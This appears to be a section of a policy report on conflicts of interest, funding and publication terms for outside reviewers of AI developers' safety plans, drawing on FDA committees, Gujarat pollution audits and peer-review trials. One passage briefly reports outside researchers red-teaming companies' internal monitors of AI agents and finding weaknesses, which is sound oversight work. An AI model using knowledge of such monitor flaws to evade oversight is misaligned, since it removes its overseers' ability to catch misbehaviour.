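The best argument for exclusion is that people are bad at noticing their own bias. The Upshot's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) describes a survey in which only 5% of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists. It also describes doctors who took free trips to learn about new drugs. Most of those interviewed said the trips would not influence them, but their prescriptions for the drugs nearly tripled. If safety reviewers are no better at judging themselves, even an honest promise to be impartial offers little protection. A reviewer with a large shareholding could also discredit a panel even if its verdict was right.

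The best argument for including these experts is that a panel that knows too little also depends on the developer. Reviewers who have never run a large training process may have to accept the company's explanation when one goes wrong. A former employee might know which records to ask for. Supporters of inclusion add that if experts disclose their ties, readers can take those ties into account.

### How conflicted experts voted on drugs

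Much of the evidence comes from the FDA's committees, which vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. The Upshot put their chance of a favourable vote at 63%, against 52% for members overall. Those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds, or an 84% chance.

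Committee members who owned shares only in that company, or gave paid talks only for it, also tended to vote more favourably, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016). The paper does not include consulting, the most common tie, in its list of ties with this effect. A rule that treats every payment alike may therefore be too strict about some ties and too lax about others.

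Members with ties to both the company and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds of a favourable vote, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study does not establish that having many clients makes an expert impartial. The published p-value implies a plausible range of about 0.8 to 1.75 for the true ratio. That range includes 1.49, the ratio for the other group of conflicted members, so the two groups may not differ at all.

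There is also reason to doubt that a similar pattern would appear in AI. Approving one company's drug can reduce another's sales, so an expert with ties to both may have conflicting incentives. AI developers often share an interest in lenient standards, so each additional tie may give an expert more reason to accept a weak test.

The study cannot show that money changed anyone's vote, because companies may choose advisers who already like their products, which would produce the same pattern. But a panel that includes such people would still lean towards the company, so the organiser has a reason to care about financial ties in either case.

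Biased votes can change a panel's decision, but they don't always. In a 2006 study, Peter Lurie and colleagues found that removing members with conflicts of interest would not have changed the outcome of any FDA meeting they examined, but their data ended in 2004. In February 2005, a panel considered whether three painkillers, including Vioxx and Bextra, should be on sale despite evidence that such drugs could cause heart attacks. The ten members with ties to the makers voted for the drugs 93% of the time, and the others 56%. The New York Times calculated that without those ten, the panel would have voted against both Vioxx and Bextra.

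Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts affect their votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) reports that after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval became more common. It also found that expertise predicted votes better than conflicts did. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the result is a reason not to assume that a panel without conflicts will be tougher.

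### Can readers correct for a declared bias?

In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment on disclosure. One student guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Another student, the adviser, looked more closely and suggested a figure. The researchers paid some advisers more if the guess was accurate and others more if it was high. They told some guessers that their adviser gained from a high guess.

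Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who gained from a high guess suggested about $20 when their conflict was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed. Guessers discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than guessers who weren't told about the conflict.

The researchers suggested two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may have raised their figure because they expected the guesser to discount it. They may also have felt that a guesser who had been warned had no right to complain. Either could happen in a safety review. For example, an employee who discloses that they own shares may then feel free to argue the company's side.

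The advisers in the experiment were anonymous and gave a single number, whereas a safety reviewer signs a long argument that other experts can check. Disclosure is more useful in a review because it can prompt someone to check a particular claim, which the guessers could not do.

Disclosure may also discourage people from acquiring conflicts. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, many avoided it if they would have to disclose it. This could work for an academic who can sell shares or decline a consulting contract, but it is unlikely to work for a company's employee. Disclosure should be compulsory, but it doesn't make someone with a large stake safe to put on a panel.

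### Is bias worse than ignorance?

How much exclusion harms a review depends on who replaces the excluded expert. Suppose a panel of five decides by majority, its members make mistakes independently, and each unbiased expert passes 30% of flawed plans, as in the earlier example. The table shows what happens when four members are unbiased experts and the fifth varies. For the two biased experts, it uses the increases in odds that Pham-Kanter found.

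| Fifth member | Flawed plans this member passes | Flawed plans the panel passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased expert | 30% | 16% |
| Expert as biased as FDA members with ties only to the sponsor | 39% | 19% |
| Unbiased person who can only guess | 50% | 22% |
| Expert as biased as members of the sponsor's advisory boards | 68% | 26% |
| Someone who always votes to pass | 100% | 35% |

A mildly biased expert does less damage than an impartial person who has to guess, but a strongly biased one does more. The drug figures may not apply to AI, and a persuasive, biased expert could also sway the other four members. Still, the calculation suggests that banning everyone with a small tie to an AI company could do harm if their replacements don't understand the subject. An employee's or large shareholder's bias is more likely to outweigh their expertise, but the panel can still question them and give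 the vote to someone else.

### Rules in other fields

**Recusal** means stepping aside from a particular decision because of a conflict of interest. It suits someone with one clear tie who can still help with other cases. Under the *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors reviewers and panellists* from UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, reviewers have a conflict if they own any shares in a company named in an application or receive more than £5,000 a year in personal payments from the applicant's organisation.

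American research funders have set the threshold at which researchers must disclose an interest at $10,000 a year in income or 5% of a company's shares, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*. A percentage would be a poor test for AI companies, because 5% of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion. The limit on shares should be a sum of money, with an exception for diversified pension funds.

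**Waivers** let someone take part despite a conflict. According to the same paper, the FDA has granted them when the interest was too small to be likely to affect the person's work, or when the need for their expertise outweighed the conflict. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* looked at 83 meetings and found that more than half included at least one member who had needed a waiver. These members made up about 16% of participants. Congress limited some of these waivers in 2007.

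Waivers work badly if outsiders cannot see the reasons for them. GAO later found that the FDA had not finalised guidance on how it judges conflicts, more than 13 years after a law required it. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports that the FDA grants a separate kind of waiver for ties that create only an appearance of bias. The agency uses these waivers at 27% of meetings and has never published them.

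**Balanced membership** means allowing people with interests on the panel but choosing them so that their interests offset each other. American law requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in the points of view they represent. This helps with intellectual bias, because members with opposing views will look for flaws in each other's reasoning. It works less well for financial conflicts of interest. Adding a Google employee would not balance an OpenAI employee if both companies wanted a weaker standard, and adding a campaigner who opposes all frontier AI might only produce a deadlock.

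**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before moving between an organization that reviews and one it has reviewed. Since 2002, an American accounting firm generally may not audit a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. This gives auditors less reason to please a client in the hope of a senior job there. But the wait also limits auditors' job options, so a long one may put good people off auditing altogether.

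### What AI reviewers currently promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the strictest published rule for individuals among the AI policies compared here. In a formal external review, neither the reviewing organisation nor the people conducting the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers also may not have family ties, romances or shared homes with anyone there, which is how the company defines close personal relationships. The same limits apply to everyone above the reviewers in their organisation. This is sensible, because a manager with shares could soften an impartial researcher's report.

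Anthropic calls these limits a minimum, and they leave gaps. They do not explicitly cover ordinary friendship, recent employment, talks about a future job, or shares in a rival. An engineer could leave Anthropic, sell their shares and start reviewing its models a few days later without breaking these limits. The policy also does not define a financial interest. Google owns part of Anthropic, and many people own a little of Google through a pension, so it is unclear whether such indirect holdings count.

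METR commits to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by their employees. It previously allowed donations from individual employees within limits. The stricter rule removes an indirect source of influence, because staff at AI companies have promised shares to charity and a reviewer funded from those shares would gain if the price rose. However, METR uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, for its own research and engineering as well as for testing.

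Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a market rate, but refuses any fee that depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It recuses staff who have a financial interest in the organisation they would be evaluating. The published rule covers only "that specific evaluation", so someone with shares in one AI company could apparently still evaluate its competitor. The rule also does not mention the person's managers, though Apollo has published only part of its policy.

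The auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships and impose cooling-off periods. An engineer would have to wait before auditing a former employer, and an auditor would have to wait before joining a company. Several of Brundage's many co-authors work at organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo and UL Solutions, and would probably get more work if auditing became standard. They also know which conflicts arise in practice, so their proposal is an example of why interested experts should be heard but should not make the decisions.

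A reasonable rule on shares would be stricter for people who decide the verdict than for those who only assist. Nobody who leads a review or votes on its conclusion should own shares in the developer or a direct rival. A specialist who helps with one calculation could have a small holding if the review disclosed it and someone else checked the work.

### Witness, commenter, reviewer or decider

Company experts could take part in several roles, which need different rules. An organiser can use an expert's knowledge without giving that expert power over the verdict.

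| Role | What the person may do | Ties allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | Explain tests, supply records and answer reviewers' questions | Any, including a job at the developer |
| Commenter | Submit criticism or support, and receive a reply | Any, if disclosed |
| Reviewer | See confidential evidence, grade criticisms and write the verdict | No current or recent job, shares, job talks or close personal ties with the developer or a rival; smaller ties disclosed |
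| Decider | Settle a dispute that the review leaves open | Same as for a reviewer, and no part in writing the plan or the review |

Other bodies already divide roles this way. FDA committees typically include an industry representative who does not vote, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, can invite a specialist who has important knowledge but also a conflict of interest. That person can contribute information but cannot draft the sections on cancer data or help decide the verdict.

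In the case of the developer whose model scored 33% on a laboratory test, the engineer who ran the test is the obvious witness. She can explain why the model had no web search at first and which records would show it. The reviewers should then check those records or question a colleague separately, because she has a reason to defend her own work. She should not grade the criticism or be present when the reviewers discuss it.

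How reviewers gather testimony also matters. After surveying its staff, Anthropic itself questioned the five employees who had initially disagreed with its conclusion. Their answers would have been better evidence if an outside reviewer had interviewed them without managers present.

A scientist at a rival company can comment on a safety plan. If she argues that one of its tests is too easy, the reviewers can check her argument without trusting her. She should not become a reviewer, because she would see a competitor's secrets and help decide whether its product is delayed.

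Commenters' ties still need to be public, because people tend to speak in favour of companies that pay them. Gentilini and colleagues report that among people who spoke in the public part of FDA meetings, those with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of favouring the drug as other speakers. The payments need not have changed anyone's opinion, since companies may pay for patients who are already satisfied to travel. But a committee that hears many such patients may get a misleading idea of how well the drug works. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose conflicts but does not require it, according to PharmaVoice.

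Evidence from the FDA also supports asking commenters where their money originally comes from. Kanter and Mankowitz studied the patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. Representatives often did not mention these groups at the meeting. The study did not test whether the ties affected votes, but a form that asks only about personal income would allow anyone to leave out the same ties. A charity that comments on an AI safety plan should therefore name its large donors from the industry.

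Reviewers have the most opportunity to bias a verdict unnoticed, because much of their work consists of small judgements about evidence the public cannot see. A former employee could review after a cooling-off period, but should not assess tests they designed. A professor who gets free computing credits from the company could qualify if the credits were a small part of their budget and were disclosed in the report. If the professor's laboratory could not run without the credits, commenting would be a better role.

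The **decider** needs the strictest rules because there may be nobody else who can correct the decision. Today the developer usually makes the final decision, so its employees are deciders regardless of their conflicts of interest. In that case, the company should present the decision as its own and leave the reviewers' verdict unchanged.

Separating the roles still leaves a company with some influence. A witness who has no vote can still persuade the reviewers, and reviewers who work beside a developer's staff for months may become their friends. Reviewers can limit this influence by recording what each witness told them and by holding their final discussion among themselves.

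### Would strict rules leave too few reviewers?

If every competent expert has ties to AI companies, banning people with ties would leave a panel that is easy to fool. Independent organisations also have to compete for staff with companies that pay extremely well. Someone who leaves an AI company for an independent organisation may give up valuable shares, and a cooling-off period would make it harder to go back.

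But few reviewers are needed. Twelve developers had published frameworks in 2025. If each needed two reviews a year, and each review took six person-months, as METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic did, the work would take twelve people full time. Having two independent teams do every review would take 24. Deeper audits would require more people, and no one person can cover biology, computer security and machine learning. Even so, 100 reviewers would still be a small profession.

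Outsiders can also learn what they need if they get enough access. In March 2026, a METR researcher finished a three-week attempt to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported in its *Updates* that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had done the same at OpenAI. The companies' own experts built these systems and apparently missed the flaws. Some of the outsiders who found serious gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case were new to such work. Much of the work calls for careful reasoning and experience from other safety-critical industries, which people can acquire without working for an AI company.

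Money is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for METR, the best-known reviewer. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. This shows that an organisation can refuse payment from AI companies and still grow, though it doesn't guarantee that smaller groups can hire.

Organisers can also search more widely. FDA officials told GAO that word of mouth was their most effective way to recruit advisers, but it could produce only a limited number of names. GAO concluded that broader outreach might have eased the shortage. An organiser who asks only well-known AI safety researchers for suggestions will keep hearing about the same people, many of whom know each other and the developers' staff.

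The objection is strongest for narrow subjects, such as how a particular training method affects a model's written reasoning. Perhaps only a few dozen people understand the method, and all of them work for developers. The organiser should first try calling one of them as a witness. If the panel still can't judge the evidence, a waiver could let a conflicted expert review that part of the plan, without a vote on the overall verdict. The organiser should disclose the expert's ties, what expertise the panel lacked and what was done to find someone else. The waiver should cover only one review, so the organiser must search again next time.

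## Who should choose and pay reviewers, and who can silence them?

Conflict-of-interest rules about shares and friendships apply to individual reviewers. Someone also has to hire the reviewing organisation, pay it and decide whether it may publish, and the developer usually controls at least two of these three decisions. The best evidence on how much this control matters comes from factories in western India.

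### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the water and air, and send a report to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and made inaccurate reporting grounds for losing certification.

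The system worked badly anyway. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, although a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile factory. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely examined them.

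The researchers and the board then tried a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to file this kind of audit. They chose 233 at random for the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
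- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old system. Comparison with the auditors' figures showed that 29% of audits there falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Such false reports were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less common under the new system.

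About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the board learned how much they polluted.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems, they found that firms reported more truthfully when the plant could not choose or pay them. The improvement therefore did not come only from bringing in more honest firms.

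The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy had a separate benefit. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Re-checks do little if auditors can still win business by being known as lenient, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. A higher fee alone would not have been enough, because an auditor who had previously measured nothing needed about $520 more to do the job properly, and the average fee rose by only about $420.

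### What carries over to AI

The result for firms that worked under both systems is the most relevant to AI. It suggests that choosing reviewers of good character is not enough if they still depend on the developer for their next job. The finding about fees probably applies to AI too. A reviewer whose fee covers only two weeks of work on a plan that needs ten will have to accept much of it without checking.

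Random assignment is harder to copy, because Gujarat had dozens of firms that could all do the same standard job, while few organisations can review a frontier developer's safety plan, and they have different specialities. A lottery among three qualified teams would still help, because the strictest team would get about a third of the work, whereas it might get none if developers chose. But a developer could easily cultivate good relations with all three. It may also have a good reason to reject a team, such as poor security, so it should be able to object for a stated reason and have someone else decide whether to replace the team.

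Re-checks are harder when the evidence is secret. An engineer in Gujarat could visit the same chimney ten days later and measure the same gases. A second team checking an AI review would need access to the same models, records and staff, so more people would see the developer's secrets. That team could repeat a test and compare scores, but no instrument can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so nobody can pay reviewers for accuracy on the most important judgement. Paying them for agreeing with a second reviewer would reward them for saying what everyone else says.

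The lower pollution also depended on the regulator's power to fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity. Most AI developers face nothing comparable if a reviewer finds their plan inadequate. Even in Gujarat, roughly a third of the plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, while others risked a penalty. The new system did not significantly change this share, and better reviewers likewise can't help if an AI developer refuses to be reviewed.

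### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic has written more detailed rules for external review than most developers have. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4, from July, as current. That version requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of all or part of any risk report, even if neither condition is met.

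Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them. They need experience testing for dangerous abilities and must meet the rules on shares and personal relationships. They must also have reasons to be candid, and Anthropic wants to avoid teams that "depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies" for their income and reputation. This test is sensible, because even a reviewer that works for free can need the company's cooperation to stay in business. But the word "entirely" makes the test easy to pass, since a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would technically qualify.

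The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved the report and any decisions based on it. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

Thirty days is enough to examine a written argument. METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in three weeks. Thirty days would not have been enough for METR's autumn assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, which took eleven weeks inside the company. A reviewer with a short deadline also depends more on the developer to answer questions promptly, and Anthropic says in its policy only that it expects to spend "some time" on them.

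Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, but a review that the Trust requests can be private. A private review could still persuade the board, but outsiders would not learn the verdict and might never know that the review happened.

Anthropic's own people also decide whether review is compulsory. The company judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its officers, board or Trust judge whether the redactions are significant. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz similarly complains that, across the policy as a whole, Anthropic promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one. The main protection is the Trust, which can call for a review itself, although founders and employees can together overrule it.

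### Did the November threshold make review compulsory?

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in this documentation that it did not consider the model to have met its threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

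On a literal reading, then, Anthropic has crossed the threshold as a company but has no "highly capable" model, so it does not have to commission a review. Under the policy, a company can meet the threshold either by having a model that could replace all its researchers or by seeing or expecting progress at double the earlier pace. But the rule on external review refers only to models, and it does not explain which model, if any, becomes highly capable when a company meets the threshold in the second way.

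Anthropic's list of what it plans to do at this threshold also points towards review, since it includes publishing risk reports that at least one "disinterested external party" reviews. The list does not mention redactions. But according to a footnote, it only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy, so it probably does not create a separate duty.

Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its next risk report should show how it interprets the rule. That report is due by February 2027, because the last one came out in August and the policy allows at most six months between reports. If Anthropic redacts the report heavily and still treats review as optional, its most important rule on external review will not have applied in the situation it seems designed for.

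Anthropic already invites METR to review its reports, so making review compulsory would mainly change the terms. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. Under the formal rules, it can insist only on removing confidential information. An embarrassing delay or a careless test might be non-public without being confidential.

### The terms reviewers have accepted

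A **publication veto** is a developer's contractual power to stop a review from being published. Anthropic had one over METR's March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. METR explained in an appendix that the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement and that Anthropic's editorial control was mainly for removing sensitive information. It said Anthropic also had a general veto because the process was still a pilot. Anthropic used its control lightly, with METR rewording one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's.

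Another term made the veto much less dangerous by letting METR say publicly, at any time during the process, that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had blocked the review, METR could still have told people that it existed. As the earlier arithmetic on suppressed reviews showed, readers learn much more from a missing verdict when they know that a reviewer reached one.

For its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May, METR negotiated the opposite combination. No company had the right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. But each company had a **silent exit**, meaning it could leave without the public being told, until it approved the use of its non-public information.

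All four companies stayed, but because a company could leave silently, readers cannot know whether a fifth started and then left. A company can also benefit from this right without using it, because reviewers who know it may walk out have a reason to treat it gently. Besides leaving out some unflattering claims, METR tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies on safety or ability. This may have made it easier for rivals to take part together, but it removed a way for the public to reward the most careful company.

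Each company could also redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it said the report doesn't note the removal of some interesting supporting details. Readers therefore can't count the redactions or tell which company made the most.

The terms changed again in October, when Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six people received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the six people's risk analysis. METR took no payment for the assessment it published in November, according to Bot Mutiny, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

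OpenAI's terms for outside testers are closer to those of the March review. As described earlier, OpenAI chooses the testers, offers to pay them regardless of what they find, and approves what they publish. The payment terms remove the most direct incentive to be lenient. OpenAI's right of approval matters more, because a tester who expects trouble over a harsh criticism may leave it out.

| Arrangement | Could the developer stop publication? | What could it remove? | What could the public learn about this? |
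|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | Yes, by refusing approval | Confidential material, including details of drafts | Varies; after testing GPT-5, METR listed what it had redacted |
| METR on the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Yes, through a general veto | Sensitive information | That a review was under way, and whether there were redactions |
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | No, but it could leave silently | Non-public information about itself | Only the redactions that METR thought highly relevant |
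| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | No | Any non-public information | Whether there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Formal review under Anthropic's policy | No, unless the review is private | Confidential information | Anything else, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct |

The move away from vetoes is progress, but it has not always meant that the public sees more. In March, Anthropic could have blocked the whole review but changed only one minor point. It had no veto in November, yet it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, partly because METR had seen far more secrets by then. A developer with a broad right to redact has little need for a veto, because it can let the verdict be published without the reasons for it.

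### Must reviewers make concessions to get access?

METR's defenders can argue that without concessions there would have been nothing to publish. No law obliges a developer to show METR its unreleased models or internal data, so a reviewer who insists on ideal terms may see only what is public. Four competing companies agreed to the pilot with a silent exit, and some of them might have refused without it. Concessions may also be temporary, because reviewers can ask for more once companies are used to being reviewed and find it harder to stop. METR's terms improved in this way between March and October.

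The access has also produced findings companies would not have volunteered. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of training pressure in 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much its research was speeding up.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects this defence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

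Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their conclusions, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. METR also can't demand documents or delay a release. But a reviewer with no power to stop a company can still inform regulators, investors and the public, and METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important question. Ending METR's access would also embarrass Anthropic, which has publicly promised that access and, according to its October announcement, signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

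That protection may weaken as Anthropic finds more evaluators. It already works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations in October. More evaluators would bring more expertise and make the public less dependent on METR, but Anthropic could also more easily give its most sensitive work to whichever evaluator asks for the least.

A better reply to the defence is that some concessions do not protect secrets. A developer needs to check a review for confidential information before it appears, but that does not require a general veto, a silent exit or the omission of unflattering claims. These terms protect the developer's reputation, and a reviewer could refuse them while accepting strict rules on security. The developer might then hire someone more accommodating, but reviewers could reduce that risk by agreeing on minimum terms together.

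METR has said that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. It tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. If the companies accept a second round without the silent exit, that would support the argument that early concessions lead to better terms later. If they insist on keeping it, the concession will look more permanent.

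### Other ways to choose and pay reviewers

With **uninvited ratings**, companies do not choose their reviewers. When SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks from published documents, the companies could not set the fee or block the result either. A developer can still limit what such reviewers see by publishing less. These reviewers are therefore best at exposing weak promises and bad reasoning, and can also criticise an invited reviewer who has been too lenient, but they cannot find out whether a company ran its tests properly.

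**Donations** pay for METR's work. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR later raised far more. Donations free a reviewer from relying on developers' money, but developers still control access and publication. The work also depends on donors, who may lose interest or care about some risks much more than others. Members of the public who rely on these reviews have no say in whether they continue.

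A **common fund** would be more stable. Every developer above a certain size would pay into it under a fixed formula, and an independent body would use the money to hire reviewers. The earlier estimate was that 24 people could review twelve developers twice a year, with two independent teams each time. If each person cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $12 million. That is less than a hundredth of one percent of the $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz says Anthropic alone had on hand in October.

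How the fund is run matters more than its size. If developers still chose their own reviewers, lenient reviewers would keep getting work even if the fund paid them. If developers ran the fund together, they might all prefer undemanding reviewers. If contributions were voluntary, a company could stop contributing after a harsh review. The fund would therefore need contributions that developers cannot stop at will and managers that developers do not appoint.

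**A regulator could assign reviewers** by keeping a list of qualified teams and drawing one by lot for each review. The lot matters because officials may also be biased, whether they want to please an industry their government is promoting or prefer a clean report that saves them from a difficult decision. Neither the American laws nor the EU code described earlier gives a regulator this task.

**Legally required audits** should stop developers from refusing to take part. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but the developer will hire and pay the auditor, much as plants did under Gujarat's old system. That system was also compulsory, and researchers found false reports in 29% of the audits they checked.

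The comparison is not exact, because Illinois bans payments that depend on the findings and requires developers to publish a redacted report, and a few famous companies will attract more scrutiny than hundreds of textile factories. Still, the ban does not stop an auditor from hoping to be hired again next year. Illinois could remove much of that incentive by assigning auditors itself and sending a second team to repeat part of their work. The auditors could still read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises, as the act already allows, so the change need not put many more secrets at risk.

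## How can reviewers themselves be held to account?

A reviewer who calls the risk of a catastrophe "very low" will probably look right for years, even if the review was careless. Another reviewer might do excellent work and reach the same verdict, only for a catastrophe to happen anyway. Outsiders can therefore learn little about the quality of a review from the outcome, and have to judge how the reviewer worked.

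### What a reviewer can fairly answer for

| Duty | Example of a failure | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Misses that a test left out tools customers will have | Results on a practice plan with known flaws |
| Effort | Accepts a figure without opening the file behind it | A log of the documents opened and claims checked |
| Candour | Leaves out a serious doubt to keep access | Working notes that an inspector can compare with the published verdict |
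| Confidentiality | Tells a rival how the developer trains its models | Access logs |

In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over reassurances they gave before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed about 300 people. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014. It upheld the conviction of the official, who had told a journalist that a series of small tremors posed no danger, but reduced the sentence. Whether or not criminal law was appropriate here, the appeals court drew a useful distinction. Reviewers should answer for claiming more than the evidence supported at the time, but not for failing to foresee a rare disaster.

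### Does signing a review improve it?

Medical journals have run randomised trials of ways to hold reviewers to account. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial on 125 papers submitted to the BMJ. For each paper, the journal asked one reviewer to be named to the authors and let another stay anonymous. Editors who did not know which reviews were signed gave them an average of 3.09 out of 5, against 3.06 for the anonymous ones, a negligible difference. But 35% of the people asked to sign declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. That gap was only just statistically significant, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 24 percentage points.

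In a later trial, the BMJ told some reviewers that their signed reports might appear online. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*, found that these reports were no better than the others and took an average of 182 minutes to write, compared with 157. More than half of the people the journal approached refused to take part, but the trial had no normal refusal rate to compare this with. It also included only reviewers who had already accepted that their reports might go online, and they may have been more careful than average to begin with.

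Other studies are slightly more favourable. In a trial at the British Journal of Psychiatry, 76% of reviewers agreed to sign, and signed reports scored 5.5% higher, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a survey of the research, describes the effects on quality as neutral to positive.

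These scores cover qualities such as tone and thoroughness, so a review full of mistaken criticisms could still score well. The 1999 paper cites a separate trial in which 221 people reviewed the same article, and those who had to reveal their names found no more errors than the rest. Signing therefore does little to fix incompetence, but it helps more with candour, because readers who know a reviewer's name can look for undeclared ties and compare the verdict with the reviewer's earlier ones.

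*The present and future of peer review* distinguishes publishing a review from naming its author. For safety plans, publishing the review matters more. The reviewing organisation can hardly be anonymous, because the developer knows whom it gave access to. A junior member of the team could stay unnamed in public if the organiser knows who they are and has checked them for conflicts of interest.

The BMJ also gave authors and reviewers a confidential way to report harm caused by signing, and received one report in nearly five years. However, the 2010 paper points out that general medicine has a very large pool of reviewers, so feuds are less likely than in a small field. AI safety is a small field, and many of its reviewers hope to work with the same companies again.

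### Planting errors on purpose

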